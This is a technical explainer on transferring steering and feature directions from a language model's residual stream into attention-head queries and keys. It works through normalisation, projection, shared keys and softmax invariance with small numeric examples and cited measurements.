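# Transferring feature directions from the residual stream to attention-head queries and keys

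## Feature directions and what an attention head reads

A large language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Much of the research on the inside of such models starts from the observation that a concept or behaviour, such as truthfulness, refusal or flattery of the user, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Texts that express the concept lie further along the direction than texts that do not, and adding the direction to the model's vectors while it runs can often strengthen the behaviour. Researchers usually look for these feature directions in the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token and that all its layers share. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, first multiply that vector by small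 matrices of their own. Transferring a feature direction means finding the corresponding vector inside a head, if there is one.

### The residual stream

Most of the vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that rewrote the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, in a form that is easier to analyse. A transformer begins by looking up an embedding for each token, a vector x of length d. Each layer then has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces x. Each one computes an update from a normalised copy n(x) and adds it:

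x ← x + Attention(n(x)), then x ← x + MLP(n(x))

At any depth, x is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers influence one another only through it. A block's output stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

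The individual coordinates of x have no special status. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream and attach little meaning to single coordinates.

The stream also has many more dimensions than a head. Its dimension d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often has only 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say a head's dimension is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's. A head can therefore respond to only a small part of the stream's contents, and two heads in the same layer may respond to parts that barely overlap.

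### One attention head from start to finish

Take a single head that is updating token i, using the tokens up to and including i.

An attention head starts from the attention input n(x), a normalised version of the residual stream vector x that all heads in the layer share. Layer normalisation, one common form of n, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias.

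Three matrices then project the attention input into the head's own space of length d_head:

q = W_Q n(x), k = W_K n(x), v = W_V n(x)

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's residual-stream vector, using a separate matrix for each. Each matrix has d_head rows and d columns, and its entries are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. To update a token, the head uses that token's query and the keys and values of the tokens it may draw from.

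For each earlier token j the head takes the dot product of query i with key j and divides by the square root of the head's dimension, which keeps scores from growing merely because the head space has more coordinates:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

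A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors, o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A fourth matrix, W_O, with d rows and d_head columns, maps the average to a vector of the same length as the stream. The model adds this vector, W_O o_i, to x_i.

Programmers usually implement the last step by stacking the outputs of all heads and multiplying once by a large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the results, so researchers can study one head at a time.

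Many recent models differ from this description in two details. They use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before the model takes their dot product. They also use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries, but several heads share keys and values. LLaMA 3.1 8B shares them among blocks of four heads (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, *DISCO*, 2025), so changing one set of keys affects four heads at once.

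### The query-key path and the value-output path

If one substitutes the definitions of query and key into the score, W_Q and W_K appear only as a product:

s_ij = n(x_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K n(x_j) / √d_head

This product determines which tokens the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call it the QK circuit; a plainer term is "query-key path". The content the head copies depends on another product, W_O W_V, which they call the OV circuit, or value-output path. Both products are d by d matrices, but their rank is at most d_head because both map through the smaller head space.

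The same paper illustrates this separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second forces each head to use the recorded weights. In the second run, the queries and keys have no influence, and each head applies a fixed linear map to the attention inputs. In the paper's simplified models, which have no MLPs, the output scores then become a linear function of the input tokens if normalisation is ignored.

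Separating the query-key path from the value-output path can also cause errors. Suppose a one-layer model learns to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay", and uses a single head for both. The query-key path makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the value-output path makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". The value-output path does not depend on which token is attending, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

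A feature direction can therefore enter the same head in three places. On the query side, it changes where the current token attends. On the key side, it changes how much attention a token receives from later ones. On the value side, it changes what the head passes on without changing that head's attention weights.

### How researchers find a direction

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form holds that some features correspond to directions in a model's activations, and its strong form holds that all or nearly all do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the hypothesis as the basis for steering, since a single direction for a feature gives a direct way to strengthen or weaken that feature. The strong form has known exceptions. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which has no single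 direction to transfer.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about a feature direction is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. The residual stream before a layer and a head's query space are different locations, so evidence for a direction in the first is not automatically evidence for a direction in the second.

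The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. One collects N⁺ examples with the concept and N⁻ examples without it, records the activation x for each (usually at the last token, whose vector can draw on the whole text), and computes

r = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ = (1/N⁺) Σ x⁺ and μ⁻ = (1/N⁻) Σ x⁻

An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the subject matter of the question cancels in the subtraction, and averaging reduces the remaining noise.

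The second common tool is a probe, a weight vector w fitted to labelled examples so that the dot product w · x predicts whether the concept is present. The probe defines a flat boundary between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to that boundary, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains for probes of true and false statements. Probes are usually fitted with logistic regression or support vector machines.

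Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why a probe and a difference of means can give different vectors. This can happen when truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. In an invented two-dimensional example, truth contributes plus or minus (1, 0) and the other feature independently contributes plus or minus (1, 1). The true statements are then at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along the truth direction. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Its perpendicular here lies along (1, −1), since that vector is at right angles to the other feature's direction.

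The probe is the better detector here because it classifies all four points correctly, whereas the difference of means gives two of them a score of zero. But the difference of means is better for changing the statement. Adding it, (2, 0), to the false point (0, 1) produces (2, 1), which is the true point with the other feature unchanged. Adding a multiple of the probe direction, (1, −1), changes both features. So the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for writing it even within one space, before any attention head is involved.

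A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, and researchers work out its meaning afterwards from the texts on which it is active. The best-known example, which Lee and colleagues recount, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder has an encoder, which infers how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the vectors that make up the sum. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the decoder vectors as the feature directions when following features into attention heads, and treats the encoder only as a way to estimate activity.

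### Detection and steering

Detecting a feature takes one dot product with its direction r. For a mean-difference direction, the usual rule is to subtract the midpoint of the two means from x and check whether the result has a positive dot product with r. Torop and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to checking which mean is closer to x.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

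x ← x + αr

A positive α promotes the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. α has to stay moderate, because large values damage the text as a whole. The residual stream is the most common place to add the vector, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), and a vector added there persists to the output because the stream is additive.

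Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a model represents a feature linearly from the claim that its later computation uses that representation. A probe that detects the feature supports only the first claim, but an intervention such as steering is evidence for the second if it changes the output in the expected way.

### From the stream to a head

Steering the residual stream changes the vector from which a head computes its queries, keys and values, as the equations in *Σ-Mem* (2026) set out. The head's matrices stay the same, so the query, for example, goes from W_Q n(x) to W_Q n(x + αr). Suppose that adding a direction r to the residual stream changes a behaviour. The question of transfer is whether there is a vector u, with d_head components, that changes the behaviour in the same way when added to one head's queries or to its keys, and if so, how to find it.

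Two directions in the head's query or key space could correspond to r. The carried direction is r passed through normalisation and the head's weights. The re-estimated direction is computed without r, as the difference of means over the head's queries or keys on the same examples. Either may fail, because projecting from thousands of dimensions to 128 can shrink a direction to almost nothing.

"The same job" is also ambiguous. It could mean that u has the same effect as stream steering on the head's attention weights, or on the behaviour of the whole model. The second requirement is much stronger, because a vector in the stream reaches every head in later layers, every MLP and the output, as the table shows.

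| Where the vector is added | Length | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | d | Queries, keys and values of all heads in later layers, the MLPs, and the final output |
| Attention input of one layer | d | Queries, keys and values of all heads in that layer |
| Queries of one head | d_head | Where the steered tokens attend, in that head |
| Keys of one head | d_head | How much attention the steered tokens receive, in that head |
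| Values of one head | d_head | What that head copies from the steered tokens |

A vector in one head's queries can therefore reproduce the behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour depends on where that head attends. If r acts mainly through the values, no query vector u will reproduce it. A good probe on the queries would not show that a concept affects attention, because the concept may be readable from the queries and still have no effect if the keys don't vary along the corresponding direction.

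One reason to study what an attention head reads is to learn which heads use a feature, and for what. Kamath and colleagues describe a limitation of their earlier method for tracing a model's computation, which held the attention weights fixed. It could show that a model completed a sentence about "Aunt Sally" with "Sally" because a head had copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why the head attended to that name rather than another. To explain this, they break down the attention score, which before softmax is linear in the residual stream at the query token and linear in the stream at the key token. Writing each stream vector as a sum of feature directions splits the score into one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each pair's term measures how strongly that pair pulls the head's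 attention toward the key token.

The other reason is to intervene more narrowly. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) observe that steering the stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once, making it hard to trace an unwanted side effect to its source. Steering only the queries adds a single term to the attention scores, which researchers can study or correct separately. Torop and colleagues similarly note that a vector added to the attention input shifts a head's queries and values together, in a proportion set by the head's matrices, whereas separate vectors let the researcher choose the strength of each.

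## Normalisation and projection: how a direction is changed or lost

Before a vector added to the residual stream can affect a head's queries or keys, the layer normalises the stream and the head multiplies the result by W_Q or W_K. Normalisation rescales the vector and changes its direction by an amount that depends on the token, and projection discards most of what remains. The algebra is the same for queries and keys, so the equations below use keys.

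### RMSNorm

Many recent models, including the Llama family, use root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), a simpler relative of layer normalisation. It divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ:

n(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = ‖x‖ / √d

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If every gain equals 1, n(x) has length √d whatever the length of x, so only the direction of x reaches the head.

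The gain needs no separate treatment because it can be folded into the head's matrices. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that multiplying by γ and then by W_K is the same as multiplying once by G_K = W_K diag(γ). But the gain's effect is not negligible. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and compared the stream before and after normalisation. In Llama-3-8B, the vector entering attention pointed about 20 degrees away from the stream vector. The gain accounts for all of that rotation, because dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction.

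Now add αr to the stream. The new attention input is exactly

n(x + αr) = [RMS(x) / RMS(x + αr)] n(x) + [α / RMS(x + αr)] (γ ⊙ r)

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use a decomposition of this kind to study how steering changes refusal. The second term is the direction itself, weighted by the gain and scaled by a factor that differs from token to token. The first term is a side effect of adding the direction. When the addition lengthens the stream vector, the first bracket falls below 1 and the rest of the token's attention input shrinks. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the same mechanism for small disturbances in general: if an earlier operation has inflated the state by some factor, the next normalisation shrinks a disturbance by that factor.

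For small α a simpler formula is available. Let x̂ = x / ‖x‖ be the unit vector along x. To first order, adding αr changes the length of x by α(x̂ · r). Substituting this into the definition of n and keeping only the terms proportional to α gives

n(x + αr) − n(x) ≈ (α / RMS(x)) γ ⊙ (r − (x̂ · r) x̂)

This is the local derivative of RMSNorm applied to r. The bracket removes the component of r along x, because rescaling x doesn't change the normalised output. Dividing by RMS(x) then scales what remains, and the gain reweights its coordinates. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) gives the derivative for a gain of 1, and *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) includes the gain. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the added vector's length, as does the first-order comparison of steering and fine-tuning in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and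 colleagues, 2026).

Removing the component along x loses little on average, because it removes only one of d directions. Everett found that this removal lowers the rank of the gradients by at most 0.4% of full rank in untrained networks that normalise the stream after each block. The length of the stream vector also seems to carry little information about concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit length and on the lengths alone. The first two kinds performed almost equally well, and the third stayed close to chance on every concept tested. Normalisation therefore leaves such concepts readable, but it can still distort a steering vector that overlaps with x.

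Multiplying the derivative by W_K shows the form of the distortion inside the head:

Δk ≈ (α / RMS(x)) G_K r − α (x · r / ‖x‖²) k

The first term has the same direction for every token, while the second is a multiple of the token's own key, so its direction varies from token to token.

### A four-dimensional example

In this example, x = (2, 0, 0, 2), r = (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), and every gain is 1. The head has two dimensions, and its W_K copies coordinates 1 and 2 of the attention input into the key. Without normalisation, adding r to x would change the key by (0, 0.6).

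With normalisation, the calculation runs as follows:

1. RMS(x) = √((4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4) = √2, or about 1.414.
2. The unit vector along x is (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707), and its dot product with r is 0.566. The component of r along x is therefore (0.4, 0, 0, 0.4).
3. Subtracting that component from r leaves (−0.4, 0.6, 0, 0.4).
4. Dividing by 1.414 gives (−0.283, 0.424, 0, 0.283).
5. W_K keeps the first two coordinates, so the key changes by (−0.283, 0.424) per unit of α.

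The cosine between this vector and (0, 0.6) is 0.83, an angle of about 34 degrees. The unexpected −0.283 comes from coordinate 4, which W_K does not read. Adding r makes x longer along coordinate 4, and normalisation then shrinks all the coordinates, including coordinate 1.

A second token has x = (−2, 0, 0, 2). This vector has the same length as the first token's x and the same dot product with r, but the second token's key changes by (0.283, 0.424). The two keys move in directions 67 degrees apart. The key of a third token, with x = (20, 0, 0, 20), moves in the same direction as the first token's key but only a tenth as far.

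### How much the scale varies in real models

The factor 1/RMS(x) varies between tokens, layers and models, and published measurements differ on how much. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) recorded the residual stream at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, from the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was between 1.7% and 8% of their mean. Based on these tokens alone, a researcher could treat the factor as constant within a layer.

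Across all tokens in Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, the stream vectors of Llama-3-8B had an average length of 12.1 and a maximum of 549. Normalisation multiplies each stream vector by 64 (√4,096) divided by its length. A vector of length 1 is therefore scaled by about 5.3 before the gain is applied if it is added to a stream vector of average length, but by about 0.12 if it is added to the longest. These figures pool all layers, so some of the spread reflects depth. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) reports that the marker that opens a text has an unusually small RMS at certain layers of OLMo-2, and caps the resulting amplification in its own training method.

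Outliers matter more for keys than for queries, because predicting the next word uses the last token's query but every token's key. A direction that shifts the last token's query predictably may shift earlier tokens' keys by very different amounts.

The stream vector tends to lengthen from block to block, so a vector of fixed length becomes a smaller part of it. Everett found that in untrained networks made only of feedforward blocks, the length grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks. Gupta and colleagues also observed growth with depth in trained models, though at very different rates. Average lengths also differ between model families, from 12.1 in Llama-3-8B to 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, so a value of α that works in one model is almost no guide to what will work in another.

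One remedy is to make the steering strength proportional to the norm of the residual stream, ‖x‖. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds α‖x‖ times a unit vector and tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The varying scale factor in the derivative then cancels, because ‖x‖ / RMS(x) is always √d. The unit vector's component along x still differs from token to token, and scaling the vector does not correct this.

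These formulas apply to a vector that reaches the layer unchanged. If the researcher adds it several layers earlier, the blocks in between also respond to it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning and followed the resulting shift through Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the shift at each token with the average shift over the dataset. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, then declined but never fell below 0.3, and rose again in later layers. A head far from the injection point therefore receives related but different shifts at different tokens.

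### Large additions saturate

Doubling α would double the change in the key without normalisation, but RMSNorm makes the change level off. This is because the normalised attention input has a fixed length when the gain is 1 and lies on a fixed ellipsoid otherwise. As α grows, n(x + αr) approaches √d γ ⊙ r / ‖r‖, which doesn't depend on x. All steered tokens then have nearly the same attention input, so the head loses the information that distinguished them.

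The first token of the example, whose key starts at (1.414, 0), shows how quickly this happens:

| α | Actual change in the key | Length of the change | Length predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.028, 0.042) | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 1 | (−0.269, 0.344) | 0.436 | 0.510 |
| 10 | (−1.076, 1.014) | 1.479 | 5.099 |
| 100 | (−1.375, 1.181) | 1.812 | 50.99 |
| Limit | (−1.414, 1.200) | 1.855 | no limit |

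At α = 1 the added vector is about a third as long as x, and the derivative overstates the change by 17%. At α = 10 its estimate is more than three times the actual change. A carried direction computed from the derivative is therefore a good approximation only when steering is weak.

Effects can weaken at high strength for reasons other than normalisation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a simplified model that has no normalisation and computes its output scores as a linear function of the steered vector. In this model, the probability of most tokens still rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, because the softmax divides a fixed total probability among the tokens. A peak in a behaviour as α increases may therefore reflect saturation, but is not enough to establish it.

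Sinii and colleagues found a more direct case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained a separate vector for each layer, and the vectors added at layers 23 and 24 improved accuracy less than those at neighbouring layers. They traced this to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. The normalisation limited these vectors even though they had been optimised for their effect on the final answer, with all later layers in place. A mean-difference direction is computed without any such optimisation.

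Rescaling the steered vector to its original length does not undo the saturation. RMSNorm divides out the vector's length, so the next attention layer receives the same input either way. Rescaling does affect later layers, because other blocks add their outputs to a shorter or longer stream. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, strictly preserving the length can badly damage the model's fluency and general ability when steering turns the vector through a large angle.

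### What layer normalisation adds

Older models, such as GPT-2, use full layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Gupta and colleagues point out that this removes the component of x along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1).

The derivative has the same form as before, with centred vectors. Write x_c and r_c for x and r after subtracting the mean of each vector's own coordinates, and x̂_c for the unit vector along x_c. Then the change in the attention input is approximately

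(α / RMS(x_c)) γ ⊙ (r_c − (x̂_c · r_c) x̂_c)

LayerNorm's learned bias is the same before and after steering, so it cancels in the difference between the two attention inputs. Compared with RMSNorm, LayerNorm additionally removes only the component of r along the all-ones vector. A direction with equal coordinates would therefore change the stream but not the attention input.

This loss is usually small. In six of the seven models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the stream vectors were on average within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle to the all-ones vector, so there was almost nothing to remove. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the average angle was 101 degrees. At that angle, the all-ones component makes up about 4% of the squared length. These measurements are of whole stream vectors. A researcher can check the loss for a particular feature direction by averaging its coordinates.

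### Projection discards most dimensions

The second step, projection by W_K, removes much more. The rank of W_K is at most d_head, so when d = 4,096 and d_head = 128, its null space has at least 3,968 dimensions. Any component of the attention input in this null space contributes nothing to the key. Rotary position embedding rotates the key after this projection, so it cannot restore what W_K has removed.

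The singular value decomposition shows which directions survive. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple terms:

G_K = σ₁ a₁ b₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂ b₂ᵀ + … , with at most d_head terms

The b vectors are perpendicular unit vectors in the stream, the a vectors are perpendicular unit vectors in head space, and the singular values σ are positive numbers. The head measures how far r extends along each b, multiplies the result by the matching σ, and places it along the matching a. The squared length of the image is therefore

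‖G_K r‖² = σ₁² (b₁ · r)² + σ₂² (b₂ · r)² + …

A direction can weaken because it lies mostly outside the space that the b vectors span, or because it lies inside that space but along b vectors with small singular values.

If G_K has 128 perpendicular rows of unit length in 4,096 dimensions, all its singular values are 1, and a random unit vector projected through it keeps on average 128 / 4,096, or about 3.1%, of its squared length. Its length falls to about 18% of the original. Nearly all random directions keep between 2% and 4.3% of their squared length.

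Learned directions are not random. Training adjusts W_K to read whatever helps the head, so it may have aligned the matrix with a feature or left that feature in the null space, and the dimensions alone don't determine which. A useful baseline for a unit vector r is the average of ‖G_K r‖² over random unit vectors, which equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by d. If r only matches this average, the head reads it no better than a typical random direction. With equal singular values, the best possible direction gives 32 times the average.

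A direction lost in the projection can still change a head's keys through normalisation. In the example, the vector (0, 0, 0, 1) is in the null space of W_K, yet adding it to x = (2, 0, 0, 2) changes the key by about (−0.354, 0) per unit of α. Only the second term in the formula for Δk remains, and it shrinks the existing key. A change in a head's keys after steering therefore does not prove that the head reads the concept, because the keys may only have become shorter. The tilt also tends to be worst for directions that the head barely reads, because the first term is then small while the second need not be.

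### Shared keys

Grouped-query attention further reduces the number of residual-stream dimensions that can affect a layer's keys. Llama 3.1 8B has a 4,096-dimensional stream and 32 query heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions. Every four query heads share one key head, so a layer has only 8 key heads. Their stacked key matrices have 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows, so the layer's keys can depend on at most 1,024 dimensions of the stream, and at least 3,072 dimensions have no effect on any key. If the stacked rows were orthonormal, a random direction would keep about 25% of its squared length across the eight heads.

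The queries have no such limit, because the 32 query matrices have 4,096 rows between them, enough to cover the whole stream. A feature can therefore reach a layer's queries but be absent from all its keys. The feature is lost only to that layer's attention. It stays in the stream, and a later layer with different matrices may read it.

Sharing also makes a key-side intervention less selective. Suppose three query heads share the key from the example, and steering shifts one token's key by (−0.283, 0.424). The score changes by the dot product of the query and this shift, divided by √2 because the head has two dimensions:

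| Query | Change in the token's score |
|---|---|
| (0, 3) | +0.9 |
| (3, 0) | −0.6 |
| (3, 2) | 0 |

Shifting one key raises the token's score in the first head, lowers it in the second and has no effect in the third. Adding a vector to one head's queries avoids this because it changes the scores in that head only.

### Surviving in the key is not enough

The third row of the table shows a shift that is nonzero after projection but has no effect. The effect of a key shift depends on its alignment with the queries. If every query is perpendicular to the shift, no score changes.

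The length of a direction's image in the keys means little by itself, because multiplying W_K by 10 and dividing W_Q by 10 makes every key ten times longer but leaves every score the same. More generally, in a head without rotary position embedding, one can stretch or skew the key space in any invertible way and adjust W_Q to compensate. By contrast, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the residual stream permits only rotations and an overall change of scale, because RMSNorm maps every state to a sphere. These preserve angles, so angles between directions in the stream are meaningful in a way that angles between raw keys are not.

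The product W_Qᵀ W_K is free of this ambiguity. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of at most d_head modes, each with a singular value σ_m, a query-side direction u_m and a key-side direction v_m. If steering changes the attention input of token j by Δ, the score that token i gives it changes by

Δs_ij = Σ_m σ_m (u_m · n(x_i)) (v_m · Δ) / √d_head

Each term multiplies the strength of the mode by the components of the query and the steered change along it. If any of these three factors is close to zero, the mode contributes almost nothing.

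### How much of the rank real inputs use

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, measured how many of these modes matter on real data. They measured the variance of tokens in a set of sample texts along u_m and v_m, then scored each mode by its singular value times the geometric mean of the two variances. They kept the smallest set of modes that accounted for a chosen share of the total score and deleted the rest without retraining. If performance holds, the model was not relying on the deleted modes for that task.

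The variances matter because the softmax cancels any amount that is added equally to all of a query's scores. A mode adds such an amount when all tokens have the same value along v_m, so it can have a large singular value and still not affect attention. Sanyal and colleagues compared their score with a ranking by singular value alone in layers 4 to 7 of the language model RoBERTa-base, using the NewsQA question-answering test. The intact model had an F1 score of 70.81 (F1 measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, up to 100). F1 fell to 59.77 with their score and to 20.73 with the singular-value ranking, even though the latter kept about ten more modes per head. The weights alone are thus a poor guide to which parts of head space matter.

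In the last four of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers, heads kept on average 29 of their 64 modes when the method discarded 30% of the total score. F1 on another question-answering test, SQuAD 2.0, went from 83.01 to 82.85. More than half the available rank made almost no difference to that task. The same threshold did serious damage elsewhere in the model, and Llama-2-7B showed a milder version of the same contrast:

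| Model and test | Share of score discarded | Intact model | Layers marked as redundant | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 30% | 83.01 | 82.85 (layers 8–11) | 52.23 (layers 4–7) |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU knowledge test (% correct) | 10% | 45.30 | 44.65 (layers 8–11) | 40.85 (layers 4–7) |
| Llama-2-7B, WikiText-2 (perplexity, lower is better) | 10% | 5.47 | 5.58 (layers 8–11) | 8.11 (layers 4–7) |

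Unused rank therefore varies by layer and task, so no single fraction describes a whole model. Deleting modes can reduce performance even in layers marked as redundant. In Llama-2-7B, deleting modes from layers 8 to 11 lowered an answer-overlap score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 0.536 to 0.495.

The variance score can also be zero for a mode that affects attention. If the queries all have the same large value along u_m while the keys vary along v_m, the score is zero because the queries do not vary, but the mode still makes every query attend more to the same tokens. A feature that makes a token attract attention from everywhere could work this way. For a key-side direction to affect attention, the queries need a non-zero component along the mode, but they need to vary only if the effect is to differ between queries.

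In current models with rotary position embedding, W_Qᵀ W_K describes the interaction exactly only between tokens at the same position. Sanyal and colleagues use it as an approximation for Llama-2-7B. They do not cover grouped-query attention, where a mode that one head leaves unused may matter to another head that shares its keys.

Their tests also average over ordinary inputs. A mode that carries a rare concept, such as a request the model should refuse, could disappear without changing a question-answering score. To check whether a given r reaches the attention scores, a researcher has to compute its components along the v vectors and measure the queries on prompts that contain the concept.

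## How a shifted query or key changes attention weights

A direction that survives normalisation and projection changes a head's attention scores, which softmax converts into weights before the model uses them. Softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so a shift that adds the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

### What softmax ignores

Suppose that the same number c is added to every score that token i gives. Each exponential becomes exp(s_ij + c) = exp(c) exp(s_ij), so the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

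exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_m exp(s_im + c) = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Adding the same number c to all of a query's scores does not change its attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) gives the example of scores 0.1 and 0.2, which produce the same weights as 5.1 and 5.2. The number c can differ between queries because softmax normalizes each query's scores separately.

The same paper applies this to the learned bias vector b that many transformers add to every key. The bias adds q_i · b to all of query i's scores, so it has no effect on the weights. To check this, the researchers overwrote the key biases of pretrained language models with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers and ran 100 sentences through the models. The final hidden states changed only by amounts they attributed to rounding error. Overwriting the query or value biases changed the outputs substantially.

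Trained keys can contain a large common component of this kind. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) used 5,000 images to measure the ratio of the mean key's length to the average length of individual keys. The ratio was about 0.5 in a pretrained image model and about 0.07 in a randomly initialised one. The common component caused problems only when the researchers replaced softmax attention with a mechanism that lacks this invariance.

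### Shifting a query

Let u be a vector in head space, added to query i with strength α. The score of token j then changes by α u · k_j / √d_head. To see what happens to the weights, divide the new weight of token j by the new weight of another token m. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

A′_ij / A′_im = (A_ij / A_im) exp(α u · (k_j − k_m) / √d_head)

Adding a vector u to a query multiplies the ratio of two tokens' attention weights by an exponential whose exponent, for a given u, depends only on the difference between the tokens' keys. Tokens whose keys lie further along u gain attention at the expense of the others. This is the central formula in the first proposition of Torop and colleagues, whose method, DISCO, adds mean-difference vectors to queries and values.

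If u is perpendicular to all the differences between keys, it doesn't change the attention weights, however long it is. Luo and colleagues prove that the weights stay the same if and only if u is perpendicular to every key after the mean key has been subtracted, which is an equivalent condition. The mean key doesn't matter because its dot product with u is the same for every token.

The table works through the formula for three tokens.

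| Starting weights | Added to the scores | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.91, 0.03, 0.07 |

In the first row, the exponentials of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives the new weights. The second row adds 5 to every term, which doesn't change the weights. The third row doubles α, which squares the factors, so the third token gets most of the attention. In the last row, the head's attention is already concentrated, so the same shift moves only about 7% of it. The effect of u therefore also depends on the prompt.

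A query shift can only redistribute attention among tokens already in the context. If none of them carries information relevant to the concept, a better choice of u will not supply it.

### Shifting every key by the same vector

Adding βc to every key, where c is a fixed vector in head space and β is its strength, changes each of query i's scores by β q_i · c / √d_head. This change is the same for every key j, so softmax cancels it. If the queries are also shifted by αu, the key shift contributes one more term, αβ u · c / √d_head, which is also the same for every token. Adding the same vector to all of a head's keys therefore leaves its attention weights unchanged, which is the rest of Torop and colleagues' proposition.

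They therefore steer queries and values but not keys, which still gave the best result in 13 of their 16 behavioural comparisons. They also found that many key spaces separate examples with a concept from examples without it, so a concept can be easy to read from a head's keys even though adding its direction to all of them has no effect.

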